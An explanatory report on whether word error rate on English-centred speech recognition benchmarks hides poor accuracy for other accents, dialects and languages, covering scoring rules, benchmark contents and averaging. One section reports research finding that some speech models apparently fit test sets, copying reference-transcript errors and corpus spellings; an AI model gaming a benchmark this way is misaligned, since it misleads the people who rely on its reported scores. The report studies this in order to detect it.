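# Whether word error rate on English-centred benchmarks hides poor speech recognition for other languages, accents and dialects

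## How speech recognition is scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and give instructions to their phones. Hospitals, probation services and police forces have also begun to use it to transcribe conversations, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) describe in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*. Its accuracy is usually reported as a word error rate (WER), which is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, the top systems now average around 4.4%, or fewer than one word in twenty. Whether transcription works this well for everyone depends on how the rate is measured.

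### Lining up two texts

A test needs recordings and, for each recording, a reference transcript: the text that a person has settled on as the right answer. The tester runs the recordings through the system, and a program lines up the output with the reference transcript in whichever way needs the fewest changes to turn one into the other. A wrong word in place of the right one is a substitution (S), a missing word is a deletion (D) and an extra word is an insertion (I). With N for the number of words in the reference transcript,

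WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a speaker says "turn the heat off at nine" and the system writes "turn heat of at night nine".

| Reference | turn | the | heat | off | at | – | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | turn | – | heat | of | at | night | nine |
| Error | | D | | S | | I | |

The output leaves out "the", has "of" instead of "off" and adds "night". Three errors over six words make a WER of 50%. The number of errors depends on how the words are lined up. Comparing them position by position would give four errors, because the missing "the" shifts the words after it by one place until the extra "night" brings them back into line.

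*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example from a recorded phone call. A speech recogniser transcribed the caller's "I left the portable phone upstairs last night" as "I love to portable form of stores last night". The full utterance has thirteen words and its transcript has ten errors, so the WER is 76.9%. For a full test set, testers commonly add up all the errors and divide by the total number of reference words, though a ranking may instead average the rates of several test sets. For languages written without spaces, such as Mandarin, they often count characters instead of words, which gives a character error rate (CER).

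WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not add to N. One of the thirteen young men in Harrington and colleagues' recordings said "summer's", and the system wrote "some of us". Under the usual rules, that is one substitution and two insertions against a single word, a WER of 300%. The rate passes 100% whenever inserted words outnumber correct ones, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) explains. This can happen when a system gets stuck and keeps repeating a phrase, as *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) notes, and a few such outputs can badly distort an average.

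Match error rate is a variant of word error rate that also counts insertions in the denominator, so it cannot exceed 100%. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to eleven ASR services and got averages of 9.9% and 10.2%. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters for systems that work reasonably well, but it could matter a good deal for a language that a system can barely transcribe.

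### Every error counts the same

A system might transcribe "I was at home" as "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". Harrington and colleagues point out that each version has one error over four words, a word error rate of 25%, although "I was home" is harmless and the other two could mislead a police investigation. In about an hour of conversation by young men from Bradford and Leicester, they judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, and that about a quarter lost it while still making sense and sounding like what the speaker had said, which makes them hard for a proofreader to catch. They counted any change of meaning, including small ones such as "didn't" becoming "don't".

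For *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians compare 298 patients' remarks with automatic transcripts and say whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER only weakly separated the harmless transcripts from the dangerous ones. A single wrong word can reverse a remark's meaning, as in their example, where "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding". Their sample contained only remarks with at least one discrepancy, averaging around eleven words, so the finding applies to comparisons between individual faulty sentences. Over thousands of sentences, a lower WER presumably still means fewer dangerous mistakes.

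An average can also hide which words a system gets wrong. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) imagine a voicemail service with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong. Users would probably prefer a service with a WER of 3.5% that gets the numbers right.

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found something similar when they dictated English messages to eleven systems. In a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe scored almost the same, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, and the gap was mostly due to words missing from Zoom's output. A single person read all of those messages, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but in a second test with 107 speakers, some systems also lost many whispered words and others almost none.

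Researchers know all this but still use WER because it is simple, a computer can calculate it over any amount of text, and they have not agreed on a replacement that suits every application.

### What counts as a difference

The reference transcript depends on the transcriber's choices, such as whether to write "wanna" or "want to" and whether to include hesitations. Mansoor and colleagues made two reference transcripts for the same 106 messages, one with the script the reader meant to say and one with what they actually said, including slips and repetitions. The two differ by 453 words out of 10,776. A system that wrote down every word as spoken would therefore have a WER of about 4% against the script, which is close to the error rate of today's leaderboard winners. The system from the company ElevenLabs had a WER of 12.8% against the script on its default setting, which keeps false starts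 and fillers, and 5.1% on the setting that removes them.

Transcribers also make mistakes. Both Harrington and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues produced reference transcripts by correcting the output of an ASR system, which is quicker than transcribing from scratch. This probably gives that system a small advantage, because any of its errors that the correctors miss are scored as correct, and other systems are penalised for getting those words right. Harrington and colleagues, all trained linguists, report that they missed several errors in the early rounds.

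Text normalisation is a set of rules, applied before scoring, that removes differences nobody would call mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the reference "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!" and the output "hactar analyzed that the answer isn't 42." Comparing the two as written gives six errors over nine words, a WER of 67%. Removing capitals and punctuation lowers this to 56%. If the rules also unify British and American spelling, expand "isn't" and turn number words into digits, the WER for the same output is 0%.

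The effect is large on real data too. Across Kuhn and colleagues' recordings, the average WER was 21.83% with no normalisation, 11.29% after removing capitals and punctuation, and 10.16% with the full set of rules. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, later scored nearly 700,000 transcripts in 52 languages with three software packages, each with its own rules. The average WER was 43.4%, 39.6% or 35.7%, depending on the package.

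Adding more rules does not always improve scoring, because the rules introduce errors of their own. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) tested the normaliser that OpenAI published with its Whisper system, which many researchers have adopted. It changes the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" to "it is 1225" and the output "It's 12:25" to "it is 12 25", so a perfect transcript is scored as having two errors over three words.

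Kacprzak and Fraś also show that number format can reverse a ranking. On English speeches from the European Parliament, with numbers spelled out in the reference transcripts, ordinary Whisper had a word error rate of 8.46%, and a version prompted to spell out its numbers had 8.38%. When they converted the numbers in both the references and the output to digits, ordinary Whisper did better, at 7.87% against 8.36%.

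The Open ASR Leaderboard scores every system under the same rules, which Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. The rules remove punctuation, capitals and filler words such as "um", and standardise numbers and spelling. This makes the systems' scores comparable with one another, at least on those recordings, but not with scores from elsewhere. In the March 2026 version, the top three systems had word error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. A change of rules can shift a score by much more than the differences between them.

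### Two published figures

Before running their own tests, Kuhn and colleagues collected the error rates that fifteen earlier papers, white papers and company websites had reported for ASR services. The rates ranged from 3.8% to 45.0%. Microsoft's services had an error rate of about 5% in one source and 45% in another. Kuhn and colleagues warn against comparing the figures because the sources used different recordings, tested at different dates and normalised the text to different degrees. Self-interest may also have influenced the results. In nine of the fifteen sources, the company that did the testing had the lowest error rate, though for four of those nine the survey lists no other company's result. The services have changed since the survey, but the same reasons for caution still apply.

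Two WERs are comparable only if they come from the same recordings and the same scoring rules. CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, averaged 6.67% on the leaderboard in March 2026, but when Harrington and colleagues used it, the errors came to around 10% of the transcripts. Bradford and Leicester accents may explain some of the gap, but the recordings and rules also differed. The young men in the study were chatting, while the leaderboard mixes several kinds of speech. Harrington and colleagues also kept hesitations in the count, which raises the rate, and treated a run of wrong words such as "some of us" as one error, which lowers it. Comparisons between groups of speakers need still more care, because each group necessarily made different recordings.

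### Accents, dialects and ways of speaking

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language shared by people from the same region or social group, or by people who grew up with the same other language. A dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. The distinction affects scoring. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, a speaker says "they was" and the system writes "they were". The scoring program counts an error if the transcriber kept the dialect form, but not if the transcriber changed it to "they were".

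A first-language speaker learned the language in early childhood, while a second-language speaker learned it later, after another language, and usually carries over some of that earlier language's sounds and rhythm.

Recognition accuracy depends on how people speak as well as who they are. In read speech, the speaker reads a text aloud, as in an audiobook. Spontaneous speech is unscripted, with hesitations, repairs and people talking over each other. Jurafsky and Martin rank read speech among the easier kinds to recognise and conversation between people as the hardest. They suggest that people speak more slowly and clearly when they read without an audience or talk to a machine. They add that systems do better on the dialect or variety they were trained on, and that regional and ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for a system trained only on speakers of standard dialects.

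In June 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested eleven services on three-minute extracts from university lectures, thirty by speakers close to standard British or American English and thirty by second-language speakers of English. The average WER was 7.0% for the first group and 10.2% for the second. The difference was 8 percentage points for Google (20.1% against 28.1%) and less than half a point for Whisper (2.9% against 3.3%), so the effect of accent depended a lot on the system. The recordings were fairly easy, because the speakers were practised lecturers whom the researchers had picked partly for being intelligible.

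The average error rate for all sixty extracts, about 8.6%, gives no sign of a difference. A single average like this, which a company reports for its system or a leaderboard uses to rank it, is called a headline error rate. Many studies have found that ASR works less well for some groups of speakers than for others, but Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that these studies used inconsistent methods. Two questions remain. Can a low headline error rate coexist with high error rates for groups identifiable in advance, such as speakers of a particular language, accent or dialect? And could someone reading the headline figure tell? Both answers depend a good deal on whose voices are in the test recordings.

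## What the standard test sets contain

Most published error rates for speech recognition systems come from a handful of benchmarks, which are public collections of recordings with reference transcripts. The makers of these benchmarks mostly used sources where recorded speech was free and plentiful, such as audiobook sites and parliaments, and few of them noted the speakers' accents.

### Audiobooks read by volunteers

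LibriSpeech is arguably the benchmark that academic researchers use most, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025). Its recordings come from LibriVox, where volunteers read books aloud and give the recordings away. Vassil Panayotov cut the readings into short pieces and aligned them with the text of the books, which serves as the reference transcript, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*. *LibriTTS* (2019) reports that the collection holds 982 hours of English by 2,484 readers. Nearly all of that is for training, and the test recordings last about ten and a half hours.

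LibriSpeech's test set has two halves, "clean" and "other", which its makers separated by how well an existing recogniser transcribed each reader. *LibriTTS* explains that they ran a system trained on recordings of Wall Street Journal text and labelled the readers with low word error rates "clean". Srivastav and colleagues describe "other" as noisier, but *LibriTTS* adds that some "clean" files contain significant background noise. Someone with a good microphone and an accent that the recogniser handled badly would have ended up in "other". The best-known LibriSpeech score, which had fallen to 1.4% by 2021 according to *ASR4REAL* (2021), therefore comes from readers whom an older system could transcribe well.

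LibriSpeech does not record its readers' accents, so the evidence about them is indirect. *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2021) reports that the LibriVox wiki's list of readers by accent has 48 speakers from the US and Canada, 26 from the UK, and one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. The list covers only a small fraction of the volunteers, but the skew is so large that the full group is probably skewed too. *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models* (2023) describes the 100-hour training portion as closer to US English than the rest of the collection. OpenSLR lists that portion as "clean", as one would expect if the Wall Street Journal recogniser did best on American readers. Researchers who want accent labels have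 to guess them. *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (2024) describes a classifier that was trained on recordings covering 53 accents and then used to label LibriVox audiobooks. The classifier was right on 86% of its own test recordings.

Multilingual LibriSpeech is built the same way from LibriVox recordings in eight languages. *MLS* (2020) reports about 44,500 hours of English and about 6,000 hours for the other seven languages together, so the collection is 88% English. It too lacks accent labels.

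### Sentences read on request

The standard tests include languages other than English. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 and opened it to any language a year later. Contributors read sentences from a screen, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches the text. A clip needs two votes in favour to be accepted. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) reported in *Common Voice* that 38 language communities were collecting recordings. Version 13 covered 110 languages, according to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024).

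The amount of recorded speech varies widely between languages. In Ardila and colleagues' figures, English had 1,087 of about 2,500 hours, from nearly 40,000 speakers. German had 340 hours. Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, had 192 hours, more than French, but from only 584 speakers, against about 3,000 for French. Tamil had five hours, and Votic, a nearly extinct language of north-west Russia, had less than one hour from two people. A test set with so few speakers measures how well a system recognises those particular voices.

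*Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) audited the accents in the English part of the 2021 Common Voice release, which had 2,015 hours of speech from more than 75,000 speakers. Contributors may leave the accent field empty, and 51% of the recordings had no accent label. Most of the labelled ones were in the English of the United States or England, which Markl describes as the two most prestigious and best-resourced varieties. She found few speakers from the Global South.

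Cámbara and colleagues counted the labelled recordings in an earlier release and found that US speakers had made 171,000 of about 321,000 clips. India had 34,000 clips from 1,068 speakers, almost as many speakers as England. Malaysia had 46 speakers, and Singapore and Wales had 33 each. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in its training data, which had about 700 labelled hours in 14 accents. Some accents had only a few hours, so the researchers merged the 14 into eight.

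Contributors originally chose their accent labels from a list. Since 2022 they have also been able to describe their own accents, as many as they like, and Mozilla tells them that an accent can reflect where they have lived and which other languages they speak. These descriptions are more faithful to how people talk, but harder to count. *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (2023), an analysis of these entries, describes the contributors' choices as diverse.

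Two features of the method probably narrow the range of speech further. Volunteers vote on each other's clips, so a listener who finds an accent hard to follow may reject a good recording. Mozilla asks voters to bear accents in mind, but Markl notes that Mozilla takes no account of who the voters are. Volunteers also read out sentences that somebody else wrote, often from Wikipedia, so a speaker from Glasgow or Lagos reveals an accent but not the grammar and vocabulary of a dialect. A system could therefore do well on every accent in Common Voice and still struggle with the same people's conversation.

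FLEURS is also a collection of read sentences, but with more even coverage. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (*FLEURS*, 2022) started with sentences that translators had already put into 101 languages, and collected about twelve hours of speech in each of 102 languages. According to *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), three native speakers recorded each of around 2,000 sentences. The English recordings are labelled "United States". Because the sentences are the same in every language, FLEURS suits comparisons between languages, but each language has only one country label, so it allows hardly any comparisons within a language. A good English score on FLEURS is therefore very weak evidence of how well a system recognises Scottish or Nigerian speakers.

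### Parliament, meetings and earnings calls

VoxPopuli consists of speeches given in the European Parliament between 2009 and 2020. The Parliament publishes recordings and transcripts of its plenary sessions on its website, and *VoxPopuli* (2021) describes software that matches the two and discards pairs that do not fit. Using existing transcripts made it easier to cover many languages, but the reference transcripts are only as accurate as the Parliament's record and the matching software. The collection has about 1,800 transcribed hours in 16 languages, including 543 in English, 282 in German, three in Estonian and two in Lithuanian. It also has 29 hours of English by non-native speakers with 15 European accents, for research on accented speech.

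The Open ASR Leaderboard bases its main ranking on eight English test sets, which it divides into clips mostly under 30 seconds long. In the March 2026 version, Srivastav and colleagues list them as follows.

| Test set | Recordings | Style | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | Read | 5.4 |
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks | Read | 5.1 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | Speeches | 5 |
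| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Speeches | 3 |
| AMI | Meetings | Spontaneous | 9 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | Read and spontaneous | 40 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | Speeches and spontaneous | 100 |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | Speeches and spontaneous | 5 |

At least three of the sets contain many speakers with accents other than mainstream American or British. Most of the people in the AMI meetings are not native speakers of English. Earnings22 was designed to include accented calls from companies around the world, and SPGISpeech has roughly 50,000 speakers with a wide range of first- and second-language accents. A system that could only transcribe mainstream American speech would probably not reach the top of this ranking. However, each set produces a single error rate for all its speakers, so the ranking does not show how well a system handles any particular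 accent.

The mixture is also narrow in who is speaking and in what setting. Most of the speakers are executives, analysts, politicians and lecturers, or people reading books aloud, and many are addressing an audience. AMI, which records meetings, is the only set that consists entirely of spontaneous speech. The leaderboard uses CORAAL, a collection of 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers, only in a separate ranking for long recordings, so it does not affect the main average. That average, which determines a system's rank, counts each set equally whatever its length, so ten and a half hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks make up a quarter of it.

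### Which tests developers choose

Developers do not have to use the leaderboard's test sets, and they usually choose their own when they publish results for a new model. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined these choices for 16 prominent models released between 2021 and 2025 by organisations including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They grouped the models into ten families, such as the versions of Whisper, and listed the test sets on which developers had reported English results for each family. This gave 61 evaluations, of which only 12 used a test set explicitly concerned with a range of accents. The evaluations covered 24 different benchmarks, counting subsets of one collection as a single benchmark, and 7 of these were concerned with accents.

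They counted Common Voice when developers reported a separate result for English, since its English part contains a range of accents. They did not count it when developers reported one figure for all its languages, as Meta did for its MMS system, because English speakers with less common accents then make up a tiny part of the total.

The same few sources also recur across their lists. Nine of the ten families have a result on LibriSpeech or Multilingual LibriSpeech, which are both recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks. The exception is Meta's SeamlessM4T, whose only listed test is FLEURS. Four families have no accent test set: SeamlessM4T, Microsoft's WavLM, and Meta's MMS and Omnilingual.

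Metzger and colleagues argue that these choices amount to a language policy, a term that normally refers to rules about which language or variety people should use in schools, courts or government. Nobody has set such rules for speech recognition, but the researchers argue that a consistent habit can have the same effect. Benchmarks let developers show that a model is better than its predecessors and notice when it has become worse at something. The developers of MMS, for example, mainly wanted to cover more languages. They openly reported that Whisper beat MMS on some standard tests, but what mattered was that MMS had not fallen too far behind.

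On this account, every developer tests on Mainstream US English, the variety of American English that broadcasters and schools treat as standard, and often on several kinds of it, such as audiobooks and telephone calls. Someone would therefore notice before release if a new model got much worse at it, but quite possibly nobody would notice if the model got worse at Vietnamese-accented English. Accent sets, where developers use them at all, also tend to cover fewer situations. Two of the families have Common Voice as their only accent set, and it consists of short read sentences.

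The developers' own reports support part of this. OpenAI tested Whisper on 14 sets, four of which count as accent sets, and it also reported results on CORAAL, which Metzger and colleagues left out of the count. NVIDIA used three accent sets out of nine for its Canary model, plus Casual Conversations, a collection designed for testing fairness. Including both would raise the total from 12 to 14 out of 61. Since two of the most prominent developers did test on accents, "policy" seems too strong a word if it suggests that the field has settled the question. The count does establish that testing on accents is optional, unlike testing on mainstream American speech. Metzger and colleagues similarly write that accent benchmarks exist but are peripheral.

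The further claim that these choices cause poor recognition of minority accents is harder to establish. It would gain support if models whose developers had tested on accents were reliably better at recognising them. Metzger and colleagues do not make that comparison, and with ten families it would not be very informative. One of their results also complicates the claim. Canary, whose developers tested on three accent sets, did worse than an older version of Whisper on English spoken with a Nkore accent, from Uganda. Earnings calls and business meetings may contain few Ugandans. If so, developers would need to test on the particular accents they care about, because doing well on a general mixture would not be enough.

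### Models that fit the test

Besides leaving out some voices, test sets can mislead through benchmark optimisation, in which a system gets a better score by learning features of a test without becoming better at transcription in general. This is hard to detect because a system that has learned the test and one that transcribes well can both have low error rates. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice AI company Hume AI, looked for cases in which the two would behave differently. It ran three probes on 11 widely used open models. Each probe relies on moments when the sound in a recording gives no good reason to write exactly what the reference transcript contains.

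Some reference transcripts are wrong, and the output of a system that follows the audio should differ from them. VoxPopuli has many such mistakes. Its transcripts systematically omit the "thank you" that speakers often begin with. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives an example in which the speaker mentions "one thousand six hundred amendments", the reference has "more than 1 amendments", and four of the 11 models also wrote "1" or "one".

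To find these errors in bulk, the researchers chose four models that are good at matching the sounds in a recording and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 likely errors, which affected 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had separately corrected part of the same test set, and 93% of the flagged errors also appeared in their corrections.

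The six models with the best word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. The other five, all at 6.5% or worse, reproduced 10% or fewer. The four judging models are all among those five, which could bias the comparison, so the researchers scored each of the four only against errors that the other three had flagged, and repeated the test with the human corrections. The same six models again had the highest rates, 38% to 52%, against 7% to 19% for the rest.

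The six models almost never transcribed "thank you" in full clips, but they transcribed it in 67% to 100% of cases when the recording was cut down to its opening words. This suggests that the omissions weren't simply due to difficulty making out the words.

For the second probe, the researchers replaced a number in a recording with silence and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. Numbers are usually, though not always, hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. On LibriSpeech, the highest-scoring models supplied the missing number in up to about 40% of cases. Cohere's model did so in 18.5% of cases on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on new recordings from the Parliament, while most of the other models showed little difference between the two.

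A stricter version of this test used the same sentences in different voices. The Cohere and NVIDIA Canary models filled in the silenced number significantly more often when given the original recording than when given a synthetic copy in the voice of a politician recorded in 2026. Both versions had the same words around the gap, so guessing from context cannot explain the difference.

The third probe uses words with two acceptable spellings that sound the same. For example, VoxPopuli's transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister". The researchers measured how often each model matched each collection's spelling and took the lower of the two rates, so a system that always uses one spelling scores 0% and one that chooses at random scores at most 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. These six models were apparently using the sound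 of the recording to identify which collection it came from.

The spellings "anyone" and "any one" are a harder case because LibriSpeech uses both, depending on the book. Eight of the 11 models still scored above 50%. The spelling is trivial, but choosing it correctly for each clip means responding to something in the recording other than the words.

### What changes on new recordings

This would matter less if the models behaved the same way on any parliamentary speech. To check, Lebryk and colleagues collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended, and prepared them the same way as VoxPopuli, including its flaws. They also added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each original VoxPopuli clip, leaving the original speech unchanged. The table gives the share of flagged reference errors that each model reproduced.

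| Model | VoxPopuli test clips | Same clips with conversation added | New Parliament recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 3% | 13% |
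| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Adding irrelevant conversation to the test clips nearly eliminated the behavior in five of the six models at the top of the table, so the original clips seem to trigger it. Removing a single pattern of internal activity from the Cohere, Canary and Parakeet models had a similar effect, raising their error rates against the flawed references and lowering them against the corrected transcripts.

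The results on the new recordings are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Five of the top six models reproduced fewer errors, but Phi-4 did not, and four of the bottom five reproduced more. The average rate fell from 22% to 14.5% for the top six and rose from about 5% to 11% for the bottom five. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points on VoxPopuli to four on new speeches from the same chamber. Rates of zero would be unrealistic, because some matches with a flagged reference presumably happen for innocent reasons, such as unclear audio or mistakes by the four judging models.

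The researchers could not say why some models reproduce the test set's errors. Speaker overlap between the training and test data does not seem to be the cause. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40% of test speakers also appear in the training portion, but these models reproduced errors no more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Most of these models had trained on less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3, which reproduces few of the errors, had trained on 40 million. Leaked test data and choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores remain possible explanations, but developers publish too little about their training to settle the question.

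Reference errors affect about 3% of VoxPopuli's words. If one group of models reproduces 22% of those errors and another 5%, the first group's word error rate is roughly half a percentage point lower for that reason alone. That is a good part of the six models' lead over the nearest other model on VoxPopuli. Because VoxPopuli is one of eight sets, the effect on the leaderboard average is about 0.06 points, slightly more than the 0.05 points that separated first from second place in March 2026. It cannot explain most of the two-point difference between Cohere's model, at 5.42%, and Whisper Large v3, at 7.44%, unless similar habits lower error rates much more on other test sets. Lebryk and colleagues examined only VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech.

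As far as this evidence goes, recent progress is mostly real, but small differences at the top of a ranking are not a good reason to prefer one system to another. On VoxPopuli, a word error rate below 3% would be a bad sign, because a system could reach it only by copying mistakes in the reference transcripts.

Lebryk and colleagues studied benchmark scores and did not measure accent gaps, so their results do not show whether benchmark optimisation makes those gaps larger or smaller. Their study is relevant to accents only because any gain from fitting a test does not help speakers outside it, whatever their accent.

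Hugging Face had already acknowledged the general risk in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, which explains that open, standardised tests make comparison possible but also make it easier to tune a model to them. In May 2026 the company added private recordings to the leaderboard, which now also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab with the results of the wrong-reference and spelling probes for all the models it ranks.

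## How an average hides a badly served group

Private recordings make it harder to tune a system to a test, but even without such tuning, the score combines results for many speakers into one number. Errors on a group's speech affect that number less when the group has less weight in it.

### Weighting by words

The usual WER for a full test set is a pooled average, in which every reference word counts the same. The result is the same as multiplying each group's WER by its share of the reference words and adding up the products. With w for a group's share,

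pooled WER = (w_A × WER_A) + (w_B × WER_B) + …

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the words in a test and group B supplies 10%.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Model 2 | 3% | 30% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The pooled average for Model 2 is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30, or 5.7%. A developer who replaced Model 1 with Model 2 could truthfully report a lower error rate, although group B would get 30 errors per hundred words instead of 25. Because group A has nine times the weight of group B, a one-point drop in its WER offsets a nine-point rise in group B's. Model 2 could have had a WER of 43% for group B and still matched Model 1's average of 7.0%.

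The macro-average counts the two groups equally and reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid. If the test mirrors the system's users, Model 2 makes fewer mistakes overall, but Model 1 works better for group B.

A pooled average limits how high a group's error rate can be, because the other groups cannot have fewer than zero errors. The highest possible rate is the pooled average divided by the group's share of the words. For group B under Model 2, that is 5.7% / 0.1, or 57%. For a group with 1% of the words, it would be 570%, which rules out almost nothing.

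*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports tests of Whisper after pruning, which removes parts of the network to make it smaller. The tests used Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings labelled with the speakers' ethnicity. At the lightest level of pruning, the WER over all 26,417 recordings fell slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the WER for Black speakers, already the highest of any group, rose. Someone who looked only at the overall WER would have concluded that the smaller model was at least as good for everyone.

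### Averaging over test sets

The Open ASR Leaderboard macro-averages word error rate (WER) over test sets, not over groups of speakers. Within each set, it pools all the words. Hume AI, which uses the same method for its own ranking, calls this corpus-level WER.

Macro-averaging gives every test set equal weight, so long ones don't dominate the result. The 100 hours of financial meetings in SPGISpeech make up 58% of the recordings in the March 2026 version of the main ranking, so they would largely determine a pooled average. In the macro-average they count for an eighth, the same as three hours of TED talks.

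Earnings22 makes up only an eighth of the average, so if a system's WER on its accented calls rose by four points, the average would rise by half a point. In March 2026 that would have moved Cohere's model from first place to seventh, so the developers would have had good reason to care. But they could also have made up the loss by cutting WER by one point on each of four other sets. Because LibriSpeech supplies two of the eight sets, a one-point cut on its audiobooks lowers the average as much as a two-point cut on the earnings calls. Users can still find a rise like this by sorting the leaderboard by results on a single public set.

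A rise for one group within a set is harder to find. If speakers with a particular accent supply a tenth of the words in one of the eight sets, they have an eightieth of the weight in the average. If their WER rose from 10% to 50%, the average would rise by half a percentage point. The WER for that set would rise by four points, but the column would not show which speakers were responsible.

Groups missing from every set have no weight in the average. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which introduces tests for English spoken with African accents, notes that the leaderboard's sets consist mostly of North American and British English. If no set includes Ghanaian speakers, a system could get every word they say wrong without changing its average, however the leaderboard weighted its sets.

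Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accented Speech Recognition*, a Google paper, that testers need a representative test set for every group, and that any overall score should take all the groups' scores into account. One option they describe is to weight each group's WER by its number of speakers. The formula is the same as for the pooled average, but it uses shares of the population instead of shares of the recorded words, so the weights no longer depend on who was recorded. They still depend on which population the tester chooses. Indian English, for example, would count for far more in an average for the world than in one for the United States. A group with 1% of the speakers would also get only 1% of the weight.

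### The leaderboard's private recordings

The private recordings that Hugging Face added in May 2026, which developers cannot download, consist of 11 sets of English speech from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, and last about 30 hours in total. They cover American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents, and both read speech and conversation. Hugging Face runs the systems on them itself and publishes five averages:

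- an overall average, in which each company's recordings count equally
- an average for scripted speech
- an average for conversational speech
- an average for American accents
- an average for all other accents

The benchmark deliberately gives no score for any single set, so that developers cannot raise their results by working on one company's data or one accent. As a result, a reader cannot see the error rate for, say, Indian English. Two of the six sets in the non-US average come from Indian speakers, and the rest come from British, Canadian and Australian speakers. If a system's error rate were six percentage points higher on both Indian sets, its non-US average would rise by only two points.

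Comparing the US average with the non-US one can also mislead, because the two contain different mixes of speech. Three of the five American sets are conversations, but only two of the six others are. Imagine a system with a WER of 4% on Americans reading and 12% on Americans in conversation, and two points more for everyone else, 6% and 14%. Its US average would be (2 × 4 + 3 × 12) / 5, or 8.8%, and its non-US average would be (4 × 6 + 2 × 14) / 6, or 8.7%. The published averages would not show the accent gap, even though it exists in both kinds of speech. Separate US and non-US averages for each style would fix this without revealing the score for any one company.

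The default average excludes the private recordings, but users can choose to include them. Appen (2026) reports that including them moved Zoom Scribe from fourth place to first, with an average of 6.24%, while IBM's Granite Speech 4.1, which led on the public sets with 5.33%, fell to second. Appen concludes that some systems' public scores overstate how well they cope with new speech. This is plausible and fits the evidence of benchmark optimisation, but Appen supplied much of the data and has an interest in its value. The ranking could also have changed because the mix of speech changed, since a system that is relatively good at conversation would gain from any set with more of it.

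Including the private recordings has a modest effect on the average because they carry little weight. They appear as two extra columns, one scripted and one conversational. If each counts the same as one of the eight public sets, Zoom's 5.47% on the public sets in March and 6.24% on all ten imply about 9.3% on the private two. Appen gives Zoom's overall private average as 9.12%, which is close enough to suggest that the calculation works roughly this way. So even with both private columns included, the accents of four countries together make up only part of a fifth of the average.

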